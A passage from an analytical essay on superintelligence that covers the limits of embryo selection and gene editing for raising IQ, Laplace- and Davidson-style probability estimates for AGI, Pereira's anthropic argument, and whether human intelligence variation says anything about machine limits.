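Better genetic scores would not add much to this gain. Nucleus says its score captures about 62 percent of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. If that is right, capturing all of it would raise the gain from 7 points to 9. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* arrived at the same bound of 9 points using data available in 2016 and 2017.

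Outside bodies doubt even the current claims. According to Freedom Bunker, a week before Nucleus launched its new model, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it can accurately identify which embryo will be smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. A February 2026 opinion piece in Live Science argues that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before parents can use it to choose embryos, and that companies are under little obligation to disclose the studies behind their products.

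Real couples would also gain less than the table shows, because the best embryo often fails to survive freezing or to implant, and so may the second best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients. Choosing the best of ten embryos with the 2016 score nominally gains 3 points, but the modelled gain was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. At the accuracy Nucleus claims, the same losses would leave gains of roughly 0.9 and 1.6 points.

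### Repeating the selection

One round of selection cannot produce a person ten standard deviations above the mean, but gains can accumulate over generations. If two people who each gained 11.5 IQ points from selection have children together, their embryos start with that gain on average, and selecting among them adds more. Thirteen rounds at the ideal rate would add about 150 points. Both parents must come from selected lines, because children with one unselected parent inherit on average only half the accumulated gain. At ordinary human generation lengths, thirteen rounds would take more than three centuries.

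Iterated embryo selection would avoid the wait. A laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, score them, and repeat the process with the best. Only embryos from the last batch would be implanted. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* describes perhaps a dozen generations, possibly within a year, at a cost of $1 million to $100 million. These are guesses from 2016 and 2017, and nobody has completed a full cycle with human cells.

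Shulman and Bostrom also see laboratory-made eggs and sperm as the important step. They expect embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, but think it could bring very large changes when combined with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Laboratory-made eggs would help even without iteration, because the number of eggs a woman can safely provide limits how many embryos there are to choose from. At the ideal rate, choosing one embryo in a thousand would cut the thirteen rounds to about seven.

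#### Why the gain would shrink

Each round uses up some of the variation that the next one depends on. The problem is worst if all the embryos descend from one couple, because every round after the first then mates brothers with sisters. The variance among the offspring soon falls by about a fifth per generation. The gain per round falls with the square root of the variance, so successive rounds add 11.5, 11.5, 10, 9, 8 points and so on. Even an unlimited number of rounds would add only about 120 points. A single average couple choosing among ten embryos at a time therefore could not produce a ten-SD child, even with a perfect score. Such close inbreeding would also expose harmful recessive mutations.

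Starting with cells from many unrelated donors solves this problem, but the final embryo would be only distantly related to any of them, which would matter to most parents. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* points out that crossing it back with the couple's own cells would undo most of the gain from selection.

#### The state of lab-grown eggs

In 2016 Japanese researchers reported healthy mice born from eggs they had grown entirely in a dish. Some of those eggs were made from the skin cells of adult mice. Human eggs have proved much harder to make. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs by moving the nuclei of skin cells into donor eggs, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. That method also uses one donor egg for every egg it makes, so it would not provide the thousands that large-scale selection needs.

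City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that Conception, a startup backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is trying to turn ordinary blood cells into human eggs, and classes such work as early-stage research. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* reports that Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight considers lab-made eggs and sperm a priority, because even an accurate score yields modest gains when there are few embryos to choose from. Iterated selection would need a reliable way to make human eggs that also works repeatedly on its own products.

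### Whether the gains would keep adding up

Hsu's calculation and the thirteen rounds both rely on effects that go on adding up well beyond the range of existing people.

#### Genes that work in combination

Some variants may help only in combination with certain others, in which case collecting favourable variants one by one would raise intelligence less than expected. Hsu uses data on relatives to argue that such combinations don't matter a great deal. The IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.77, and those of full siblings raised apart at 0.38. Siblings share about half as much of their genes as twins do and are about half as alike in IQ, as we would expect if the effects of variants add up. If combinations mattered a great deal, siblings would be less than half as alike as twins, because they would seldom inherit a whole combination. The samples are small, though, at 87 pairs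 of twins and 144 pairs of siblings. Hsu also argues that sexual reproduction keeps breaking up combinations, so natural selection works mainly through variants that help on their own.

This evidence comes from people within the existing range. In Hsu's worked example, someone six SDs above the average has about 190 fewer unfavourable variants than the average person. A ten-SD person would have about 320 fewer, and the perfect genome 1,000 fewer. A relationship that looks linear over 190 variants could easily stop being linear before 1,000. It is less likely to become far from linear before 320, so extrapolating to ten SDs is much safer than extrapolating to 100. The maize experiment gives some support for extrapolation, because breeders kept making progress long after they had left the original range, but the oil content of a kernel is a much simpler trait than intelligence.

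#### Harmful side effects

A genetic variant that raises intelligence may also have harmful effects. In The Infinitesimal, Gusev lists genetic correlations between IQ and other traits, including +0.21 with autism and −0.25 with conscientiousness. He also calculates that parents who picked the best of ten embryos for educational attainment could raise the child's risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4.

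Alexander answers in Astral Codex Ten that if your child, conceived in the usual way, came top of the class and got into Harvard, you would not be upset that such children have a slightly higher risk of anorexia. Selection picks from the same natural variation, so he argues that parents should welcome a clever child just as much when they have selected for intelligence.

Alexander is right about gains of the size that companies offer. Six points is a little over half a genetic SD. With a correlation of −0.25, that gain would lower the genetic disposition to conscientiousness by about 0.14 SD, which is too little to notice. But 150 points is about 14 genetic SDs. If the correlations held that far, the child would be about 3.5 genetic SDs below average in conscientiousness and 3 above average in liability to autism. No parent has had a child like that, so we don't know how parents would feel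 about one. A laboratory could select on many traits at once, as *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* recommends, to hold the others steady. But this would slow the gain in intelligence and protect only against side effects that someone had thought to measure.

#### Prediction outside the observed range

Researchers build polygenic scores from ordinary people, and nobody has tested one on a person eight or ten SDs above the average. Most scores also rely on markers, which are stretches of DNA that people tend to inherit together with the variants that affect intelligence. DNA is reshuffled whenever eggs and sperm form, which separates some markers from those variants, so the score becomes less accurate over successive rounds of selection. Nucleus's score predicts results on one test of verbal and numerical reasoning, and thirteen rounds of selection for that test might produce people who are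 extraordinarily good at it but not exceptional enough at other things to be superintelligent.

Gusev finds it baffling when people bring up animal breeding, because breeders control the environment, choose sires from large populations and shorten the generations. Iterated embryo selection would also shorten the generations, but the comparison with farm animals is weakest when it comes to checking predictions. A breeder can weigh the chickens and correct the predictions before choosing the next parents, while a laboratory that went through thirteen generations of embryos would not have tested any of them as people. It could let some children grow up every few rounds and test them, but the process would then no longer be fast.

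Even half of the predicted 150-point gain would be an extraordinary result. The average child would have an IQ of 175, a level that about 1 person in 3.5 million reaches naturally, but that would still be 75 points short of the ten-SD stand-in.

### Editing embryos, adults and brains

Selection can only use variants that the parents or donors carry, while editing could in principle insert any variant. Hsu's rule of thumb of 100 variants per SD implies 1,000 edits for ten SDs, and his worked example implies about 320. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the practical limit in 2016 and 2017 at a few different edits per embryo. Editing also requires more knowledge than selection, because a marker that only correlates with intelligence can help rank embryos, but changing it would not raise intelligence.

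Each edit would also have to be very safe. If each carried a 1 percent risk of serious damage, an embryo would have about a 4 percent chance of coming through 320 edits unharmed, and almost no chance with 1,000. Writing whole chromosomes from scratch would avoid making edits one by one, but *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that a full human genome would cost about $1 billion and was more than 15 years away.

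The law restricts editing more than selection. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited at a single gene to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. British law forbids clinics to implant an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has used annual funding bills since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would involve implanting one. No federal law stops American parents from choosing among their embryos by predicted IQ.

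Doctors edit genes in living patients only to treat disease. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disorder by correcting one mutation in his liver cells. Raising an adult's intelligence would require hundreds of changes in billions of brain cells. Many of the relevant gene variants probably act while the brain is forming, so changing them in an adult might do nothing.

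Brain implants have mostly restored lost abilities, such as speech and the control of a computer cursor in people with paralysis. A 2018 experiment by Robert Hampson and colleagues came closer to enhancement. They recorded activity in the hippocampus of epilepsy patients who were remembering images correctly, then played similar patterns back through electrodes in the patients' brains. Their memory test scores rose by about 35 percent. The patients already had the electrodes for medical reasons, and some had poor memories before the experiment, so the result may not carry over to healthy people. On Chalmers's definition, an implant powerful enough to make its owner superintelligent would count towards the chances of a superintelligent computer, not a superintelligent human.

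## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

We have no bell curve for machines, so we can't calculate how rare a superintelligent one would be, as we did for people. The fact that nobody has built one is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no invention existed until somebody made it. Nobody had flown a powered aeroplane before 1903 or walked on the moon before 1969.

The simplest estimate of a probability is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. If there have been no successes, the estimate is zero, whether there were three attempts or three billion. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research group that tracks AI progress, rejects this method because it gives any technology that hasn't been invented yet a zero chance of being invented.

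### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a better rule, which he illustrated with the sunrise. Suppose you know only that the sun has risen on each of the N days so far. Laplace assumed that it has the same unknown probability p of rising each day, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first day. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 80 percent after three sunrises.

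For an event that has failed to happen n times in a row, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(n + 2)

A long run of failures makes high values of p implausible. After n failures, the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p under those weights is 1/(n + 2). This is easy to remember as the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

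To look further ahead, multiply the chances of failure on each trial. Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(n + m + 1)

The rule uses only the number of successes and failures. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time. After about a dozen tosses, the rule puts the chance of heads at about three-quarters, and it would adapt just as well to a different bias. But if the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, a person soon notices the pattern, while the rule keeps giving roughly even odds. For the same reason, the rule would give the same forecast whether machines had steadily improved for seventy years or stood still.

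### The same rule for machines and people

Historians usually date the start of AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. After seventy years without a superintelligent machine, the estimated chance of one appearing is 1/72 in the next year and 10/81, or 12 percent, in the next ten years.

For people, we can count births. About 117 billion people have been born, none of them superintelligent as far as anyone knows, and another 1.3 billion will be born in the next ten years. The rule gives a 1.1 percent chance that at least one of them will be superintelligent. (The 1/n record rule gives the same figure, but for a person only slightly more intelligent than everyone before.) If we count years instead, the chance for the next ten years is 0.003 percent, because our species is about 300,000 years old.

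| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: a year of AI research | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| Human: a birth | 117 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.1% |
| Human: a year of our species' history | 300,000 | 10 | 0.003% |

The two estimates for a superintelligent human cover the same decade but differ by a factor of about 330, because one counts births as trials and the other counts years. The next ten years will add about 1 birth for every 90 so far, but only 1 year for every 30,000. Each estimate depends on how many trials lie ahead compared with how many have failed, so a shorter record of failure gives a higher probability. The machine's estimate is higher here largely because AI research is young, which isn't evidence that a superintelligent machine is easier to produce than a superintelligent person.

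Counting AI research in months instead of years makes little difference by now. With 840 failures and 120 trials to come, the chance is 12.5 percent instead of 12.3. Counting a quantity other than time can change the answer greatly.

Suppose we count each trained model as a trial, and developers have trained a million so far. The chance that the next trial succeeds falls from 1 in 72 to about 1 in a million. If developers trained only 10,000 more models over the next ten years, the chance for the decade would fall to 1 percent, about the same as for human births. If they trained another million, it would be 50 percent, and with ten million it would be 91 percent. Counting models therefore lowers the ten-year chance only if developers train few models compared with the number so far, which is not the present trend.

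The 91 percent is not believable either, because few of those ten million models would be serious attempts at superintelligence. Most would be small variations on earlier models, or programs like spam filters.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule also gives absurd estimates when there is no track record. In 1956, with no failures yet on record, it would have given AI researchers a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance in their first ten. If each birth counts as a trial, the rule gives the first human a 50 percent chance of being superintelligent.

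*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, uses Laplace's method with a different starting point to estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. A prior is a probability held before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson's is "semi-informative" because it uses only a little common knowledge about how long hard research takes.

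Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. This is a lower bar than superintelligence because the programs only have to match people, not far exceed them, and because several programs can meet it together. A superintelligent machine would normally qualify as AGI too, unless it was very expensive to run, so superintelligence by a given date is roughly no more likely than AGI by that date.

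The forecaster has to choose four things:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the very first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at one-half.
- The start date determines which failures count. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- The trial can be a year, or a given increase in research effort or computing power.
- The number of "virtual successes" controls how fast failures lower the estimate. It is the number of imaginary successes added at the start, and Davidson mostly uses one, as Laplace did.

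If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is

1/(N + n/v)

For example, suppose our initial estimate is 1/100 and we then observe 100 failures. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/200, but with ten it falls only to 1/110.

#### Choosing the first-trial probability

This choice affects the result more than any other. Davidson looks at four reference classes:

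- Ambitious technologies that an established science is trying to build are the class he finds most relevant. He lists 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. This suggests a first-trial probability between 1/300 and 1/50, where the lower figure allows for the failures that a list of successes leaves out.
- Technologies that transformed work and society are rare. Davidson assumes there have been two in all of history, which suggests less than 1/130.
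- Other transformative technologies that scientists are now trying to build provide a check. He supposes there are ten and expects fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive within a decade, which suggests less than 1/100.
- Famous mathematical conjectures have the best data but the least relevance. Mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year.

Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak. He settles on 1/300 for a year of research, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. With one virtual success, 1/300 means that someone in 1956 should have expected an even chance of AGI only after 299 years. (Epoch AI's explainer gives his first-trial probability as 4 percent, but that is his result for 2036.)

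#### What he found, and the figure for 2026

Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4 percent if each year counts as a trial. The estimate is 8 percent if a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done, and 15 percent if it is a 1 percent increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far. Both quantities were growing quickly, so many trials would fit into the years before 2036. After combining the three versions and allowing a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, he gets 8 percent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent, and 20 percent by 2100.

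Counting percentage increases as trials avoids the problem we had with counting models, because another million small models would add no trials unless the largest model got bigger. It also suits a forecaster who doesn't know whether AGI needs ten times more computing power or a million times more. Davidson found that if each extra unit of computing power or research counted equally, exponential growth would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about 20 years.

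The estimate based on computing power depends on forecasts of spending. Under Davidson's assumptions, the computing power used for the largest system doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020, and would double another 11 to 21 times by 2036. Davidson gets the lower figure by assuming that the most expensive training run in 2036 will cost $100 million. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

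With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 70 failures, the yearly version now gives a 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 percent, chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036. Davidson's figure was higher mainly because it covered 16 years instead of ten. The six extra failures since then only lowered the chance for a single year from 1/364 to 1/370.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first ten years, seen from 1956 | Chance in the next ten years, seen from 2026 |
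|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

We can correct the human figure in the same way. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 1.3 × 10²³, the rarity of the ten-SD stand-in on the bell curve, then 117 billion failures have almost no effect on the estimate. The chance that one of the next decade's births reaches that level is about 1 in 10¹⁴, not 1 percent. Someone who distrusts the curve and starts from 1 in a trillion would get about 0.1 percent. The human estimate therefore depends almost entirely on what we believe about the upper tail.

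### Trials that build on one another

The method gives every trial the same chance of success, but AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, because later researchers built on earlier work. Davidson tests this by supposing that AGI has two independent parts, both of which must succeed. He keeps the chance of success within the first century at 25 percent. Success then becomes less likely in the early years and more likely in the later ones, so the yearly estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2 to 5.4 percent.

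The estimated chance would fall sharply if we knew that several independent parts were still missing. Laplace's rule, applied from 2020, gives one missing part a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2036. The chance that three missing parts all arrive by then is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. This matters for superintelligence because it requires a large lead in nearly all fields. The calculation assumes that success with one part doesn't change the chance of success with the others, but the same advance often helps a machine in many fields at once.

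### Who chooses the reference class

Davidson's reviewers suggested other reference classes for AGI, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Such ambitions give a far lower probability than successful research programmes do, and statistics has no rule for choosing between the two classes. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's report, pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading and to medicine that extends life faster than people age.

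Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that wilder goals deserve different inputs. Alchemists started much earlier, few scientists now work on their problem, and the goal may well be impossible, whereas most experts think AGI is feasible and humans show that general intelligence can exist. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the estimate depends mostly on the forecaster's judgement. The example of humans also supports the feasibility of superintelligence less than that of AGI, because nobody has yet seen superintelligence in any form.

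Choosing a narrow class makes it easy to get a high number. If we start the record with OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, there are only eight years of failure, and Laplace's rule gives a 53 percent chance of success in the next ten. The same is true for humans. Nobody has yet been born through iterated embryo selection, so Laplace's rule would give the first such child an even chance of being superintelligent.

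A low first-trial probability largely prevents this. If it is 1/300, moving the start date from 1956 to 2018 raises the ten-year chance only from 2.6 to 3.2 percent. But the estimate then depends heavily on the choice of 1/300. That figure corresponds to a 25 percent chance of success within a century of research, and people can have sensible, if rough, opinions about that. So I think a commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer, went too far in calling the prior useless and denying that a "first trial" was clear-cut enough to have a sensible probability.

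### When direct evidence takes over

Davidson asks us to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and whether AGI has arrived, but nothing about what the machines can do. We know much more than that, and an estimate should use what we know, so Davidson offers his figure only as a starting point.

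Fairly modest evidence can outweigh the prior. Suppose we observe something that is ten times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is not. A prior of 2.6 percent means odds of about 1 to 37, and multiplying by ten gives about 10 to 37, or 21 percent. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise the probability to 73 percent. Evidence against AGI could lower it just as fast. In 2021 Davidson thought AI's weakness at tasks like writing novels and doing research was a reason to go below his prior for the next few years, but machines have since become much better at both.

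### What the prior is good for

A weak prior can still show what an extreme claim requires. Someone who puts the chance of AGI in the next ten years at one in a million needs, in the yearly version, a first-trial probability of about one in 10 million. That person should have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take another ten million years of research. Seventy years of failure can't justify that belief, so it needs some other argument, such as that AGI is impossible.

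The record also gives that argument little support. Davidson calculates that someone who started with a 20 percent credence that AGI is impossible, and otherwise accepted 1/300, should have raised that credence only to 23 percent by 2020.

Very confident optimists also need a further argument. Even Laplace's generous rule gives only a 1-in-72 chance of AGI in the next year, so anyone who expects it within twelve months must be relying on what current machines can do. Anyone who expects an ordinary birth to produce a superintelligent person soon needs further evidence too. Laplace's rule gives only about a 1 percent chance of such a birth in the next decade, even though it starts from far too favourable an assumption.

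### The anthropic argument

Another argument uses the fact that we are human as evidence. Suppose 95 percent of people have one variant of a gene and 5 percent have another. You know which variant you have but not which one is common. You should be 95 percent confident that yours is the common one, because 95 percent of people who reason this way will be right. Anthropic reasoning extends this idea by treating you as a random sample from some larger group of observers.

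*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) applies anthropic reasoning to AI++, the highest of Chalmers's three levels of machine intelligence. Pereira argues that if people build one such machine, many more will probably follow, and their enormous minds will account for most of the conscious experience there ever is. A human would then be a very unusual observer. Since we should expect to be fairly typical, he concludes that these machines will probably never account for most conscious experience, which makes it less likely that anyone will build one.

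For example, suppose you initially consider two futures equally likely. In one, superintelligent machines account for 99 percent of all conscious experience, past and future. In the other, no such machines ever exist and all conscious experience is human. A randomly chosen piece of experience has a 1 percent chance of being human in the first future and a 100 percent chance in the second. Finding that you are human therefore lowers the probability of the first future from 50 percent to about 1 percent.

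#### Which observers to count

In that example, the result comes entirely from including machines in the group. If the group contains only humans, you are certain to find that you are human in either future, so the probability stays at 50 percent.

Animals vastly outnumber us, so humans are already untypical if every conscious creature counts equally. To avoid this problem, Pereira weights observers by the size of their minds. He compares this to saying that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, even though there are more countries than oceans. He admits that nobody knows whether human minds are large enough to outweigh all the animals. The weighting is also suspicious because he needs it to make humans typical, and then uses our typicality as evidence about machines.

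Pereira rejects the philosopher John Searle's claim that a computer only shuffles symbols and understands nothing, because single neurons don't understand anything either, yet brains do. But superintelligence doesn't require consciousness, and machines without consciousness would not count as observers. His argument about observers therefore gives at most a reason to doubt that people will build conscious machines.

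Another difficulty is that the existence of future superintelligent observers is itself in dispute. Pereira borrows an example from the philosopher John Leslie in which three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand others receive them in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one. That is correct, but in this example we know that the five thousand will exist.

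Some philosophers also hold that your own existence is evidence for a world with many observers, since such a world has more observers you could have been. If the two futures contain the same amount of human experience, this reasoning would favour the future with machines by 100 to 1 and exactly cancel Pereira's effect.

A different choice of observers can even make AI seem close. Another commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* counted only people who are interested in when AI will arrive, a group that includes anyone who reads Pereira's paper. This group will grow as the date approaches. If it keeps doubling until AI arrives, about half of its members will live within one doubling period of that date, so a random member should expect AI soon.

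Even if we accept Pereira's way of counting, the argument is weak against a single superintelligent person, whose experience would be a tiny share of all human experience. It counts against superintelligent machines mainly because people could copy or enlarge them.

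## Whether human variation sets limits for machines

We know of nobody, among the 117 billion people born so far, who was far more intelligent than von Neumann. If the upper end of human ability can tell us where machines will stop, then no machine is likely to be far above him either. This section is about whether it can. Chollet reasons in a similar way in an essay that MIRI quotes and answers. He argues that if a superhuman brain could give a machine much greater abilities than a clever person has, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional control over their surroundings. The next section covers how much such people achieve.

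Human variation can set limits for machines only if people and machines develop under the same constraints. Every person so far has grown from human DNA, with a brain that fits inside a skull and runs on food. The rarity calculations describe what that process produces.

The record doesn't show a limit even for people. We would expect the top score to keep rising slowly with more births, and selective breeding might raise it much further.

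### Robert Wadlow and the crane

Robert Wadlow, an American who died in 1940, was the tallest person on reliable record, at 2.72 metres. If men average about 1.76 metres with an SD of about 7 centimetres, he stood about 14 SDs above the mean. A bell curve predicts about 1 man in 10⁴⁴ at that height. But Wadlow's pituitary gland produced far too much growth hormone, so his height was not a result of ordinary variation. He was still growing when he died at 22.

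So the curve failed even for a human being once an unusual cause was at work, although no known disorder does for intelligence what Wadlow's did for height. The curve can't predict the height of a crane. An 80-metre tower crane is more than 1,100 SDs taller than the average man, yet engineers can build one. The limits on human height come from the human body. If a man doubled in height and kept his proportions, he would weigh eight times as much, but the cross-section of his leg bones would be only four times as large. Wadlow needed leg braces to walk, and an infected blister from one of them killed him. Steel is much stronger than bone, and childbirth doesn't constrain the size of a crane as it does the size of a human.

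*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) turns this comparison into satire. Dated 1 April, it offers seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it could mean height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Another is that humans are already universally large, because anyone can stand on a chair or put on a thick sweater. A footnote concedes that lamp posts exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

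Each proof takes a real argument against superhuman machine intelligence and replaces intelligence with size. The first of these two resembles Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to ranking all minds on one line. If the same reasoning "proves" that cranes are impossible, it is flawed. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so the joke doesn't show that superintelligent machines are possible, let alone likely.

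Size and intelligence also differ in ways that weaken the height analogy. We can measure any object in metres, but AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that nobody has a general measure of performance that is meaningful across all possible minds. People had seen trees and whales before they built cranes, so they knew that larger things could exist, but nobody has seen a mind far more intelligent than our own. A builder also knows roughly what to add to make a tower taller, while it is less clear what to add to make a mind more intelligent. The analogy therefore removes a reason to think that superintelligent machines are impossible, but it doesn't otherwise make them more likely.

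### Why all human brains share one design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned about superintelligence, wrote MIRI's reply to Chollet. He argues on biological grounds that we can learn little about other kinds of mind from even the greatest human geniuses.

Suppose a new mental ability needs ten parts, each with its own gene, and half the population has each gene. The chance that one person has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Having only nine is no use, so someone who carries one of the genes benefits from it only if they also have the other nine. That happens 1 time in 512, so natural selection barely favours each gene. Sexual reproduction would also keep breaking up the full set, as in Hsu's argument about gene combinations.

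Complex abilities must evolve in small steps. A gene that is useful by itself spreads to nearly everyone, and only then can a gene that depends on it spread. If an ability needs ten genes and each is present in 99 percent of people, about 90 percent of people have all ten. So a complex ability is either nearly universal in a species or nearly absent from it.

The physicist Hans Bethe said von Neumann's brain seemed to come from "another species, an evolution beyond man". If Yudkowsky is right, this can't be literally true. Von Neumann may have had more small favourable variants than other people, but not a large mental mechanism that they lacked. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of one make and model, with the same engine, slightly different ornaments and sometimes a few missing parts. We could learn a lot about what that model can do by measuring billions of them, but not how fast vehicles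 in general can go.

This argument doesn't rule out a single mutation with a large effect, which wouldn't depend on other mutations. It also doesn't show that people differ only slightly in ability, since a small difference in an engine can make a large difference to a car's speed.

### The village idiot and Einstein

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky describes two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On his own scale, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. He points out that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Their brains are much closer in design to each other than either is to a chimpanzee's.

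When Yudkowsky showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He had grown up on science fiction and expected planet-sized computers at that end of the scale.

The diagram shows a narrow human range with a great deal of room above it. Only the room above matters for the von Neumann inference, and a narrow range does not imply it, because Einstein and the village idiot could be almost identical and both be close to the maximum. Yudkowsky admits that his examples from the far right of the diagram are fictional and that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His better evidence is that human brains are bad at some very simple tasks. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes our full concentration, although the brain has trillions of connections. The brain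 is therefore far from the best possible design for at least one kind of thinking.

AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and prospects of AI, disputes the first claim, citing several signs that people differ enormously in performance. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, a third of the entrants scored zero while at least one scored 100. AI Impacts allows that training or a mixture of unrelated skills could explain part of such gaps. It also cites the decades that machines took to get from beginner to champion in games like chess (discussed in a later section). It does not try to estimate how far ability could extend beyond the human range.

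#### Broken rocket cars

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace 2015) uses an analogy to explain how two brains of nearly the same design could differ as much as AI Impacts thinks they do. In the analogy, a yard is full of rocket cars that look alike, but some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow cars have something broken, such as a fuel tank. Fixing one takes an afternoon, because somebody has already done nearly all the work of designing a fast car. You are building your own car, which is not quite as fast as the slowest of them. The similarity of the cars in the yard doesn't mean that yours will be rocketing along as soon as it reaches two miles an hour. Getting from the first car that could manage that speed to a rocket car took about two centuries.

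People may differ for the same reason. Every child is born with some new mutations, and those that affect the brain are mostly harmful. Natural selection slowly removes the harmful ones, because people who carry more of them have slightly fewer surviving children on average. The number in the population levels off when selection removes them as fast as new ones appear.

A made-up example shows how much variation this can produce. Suppose each child has on average one new mutation that harms the brain, and each one reduces its carrier's expected number of surviving children by 1 percent. In the standard model, the average person then carries 1/0.01, or 100, of these mutations, with a standard deviation of about √100, or 10. If every mutation does the same small amount of damage, intelligence will roughly follow a bell curve.

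This calculation does not depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain. Human intelligence would vary just as much whether a simple change could double it or no improvement were possible. AI Impacts concludes that we can learn very little from human variation about how hard it is to make a human-level mind smarter. Grace adds that the variation would be informative if the harm a mutation does were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

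Grace was arguing against people who expect AI to shoot past the human range, but her point counts equally against the von Neumann inference. If people differ mainly in how much is broken, von Neumann's brain had unusually little wrong with it. His ability shows what the human design can do when it is working well, and even he probably had some faults. In the made-up example, a person with no harmful mutations would be ten SDs above average in this respect, which would happen about once in 3 × 10⁴³ births. The figure of ten depends entirely on the numbers I chose, but we can't infer from the best person on record that human brains can't be better.

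We don't know how much of the real variation comes from damage. Very high scorers appear to have fewer rare variants, which fits the theory, but common variants also matter a great deal, and they may not all be damaging.

#### Alexander's other explanations

Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, thinks this leaves too much unexplained. Mutations can explain differences between people, but surely a mouse is much further from an average person than the average person is from Einstein. If so, it is strange that chess programs took decades to improve from the level of a bad human player to that of a good one. He considers three other explanations.

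The first theory is that our brains have special hardware for some tasks and have to improvise for others. Someone who catches a ball is in effect solving hard equations in a fraction of a second, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it only runs *Minecraft*. If she needs a calculator, she has to build a very slow one out of *Minecraft* blocks. Bad chess players may be using their brains in a similar way. On this theory, people should differ less at tasks that suit the brain, such as driving. Alexander rejected it because he thought at the time that self-driving cars had stalled at a level between the worst and the best human drivers.

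The second is that a machine may be far better than us at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and so end up in the human range overall. This is surely true of many machines, and close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel mean by strange intelligence. But Alexander is surprised that the average lands inside the human range so often.

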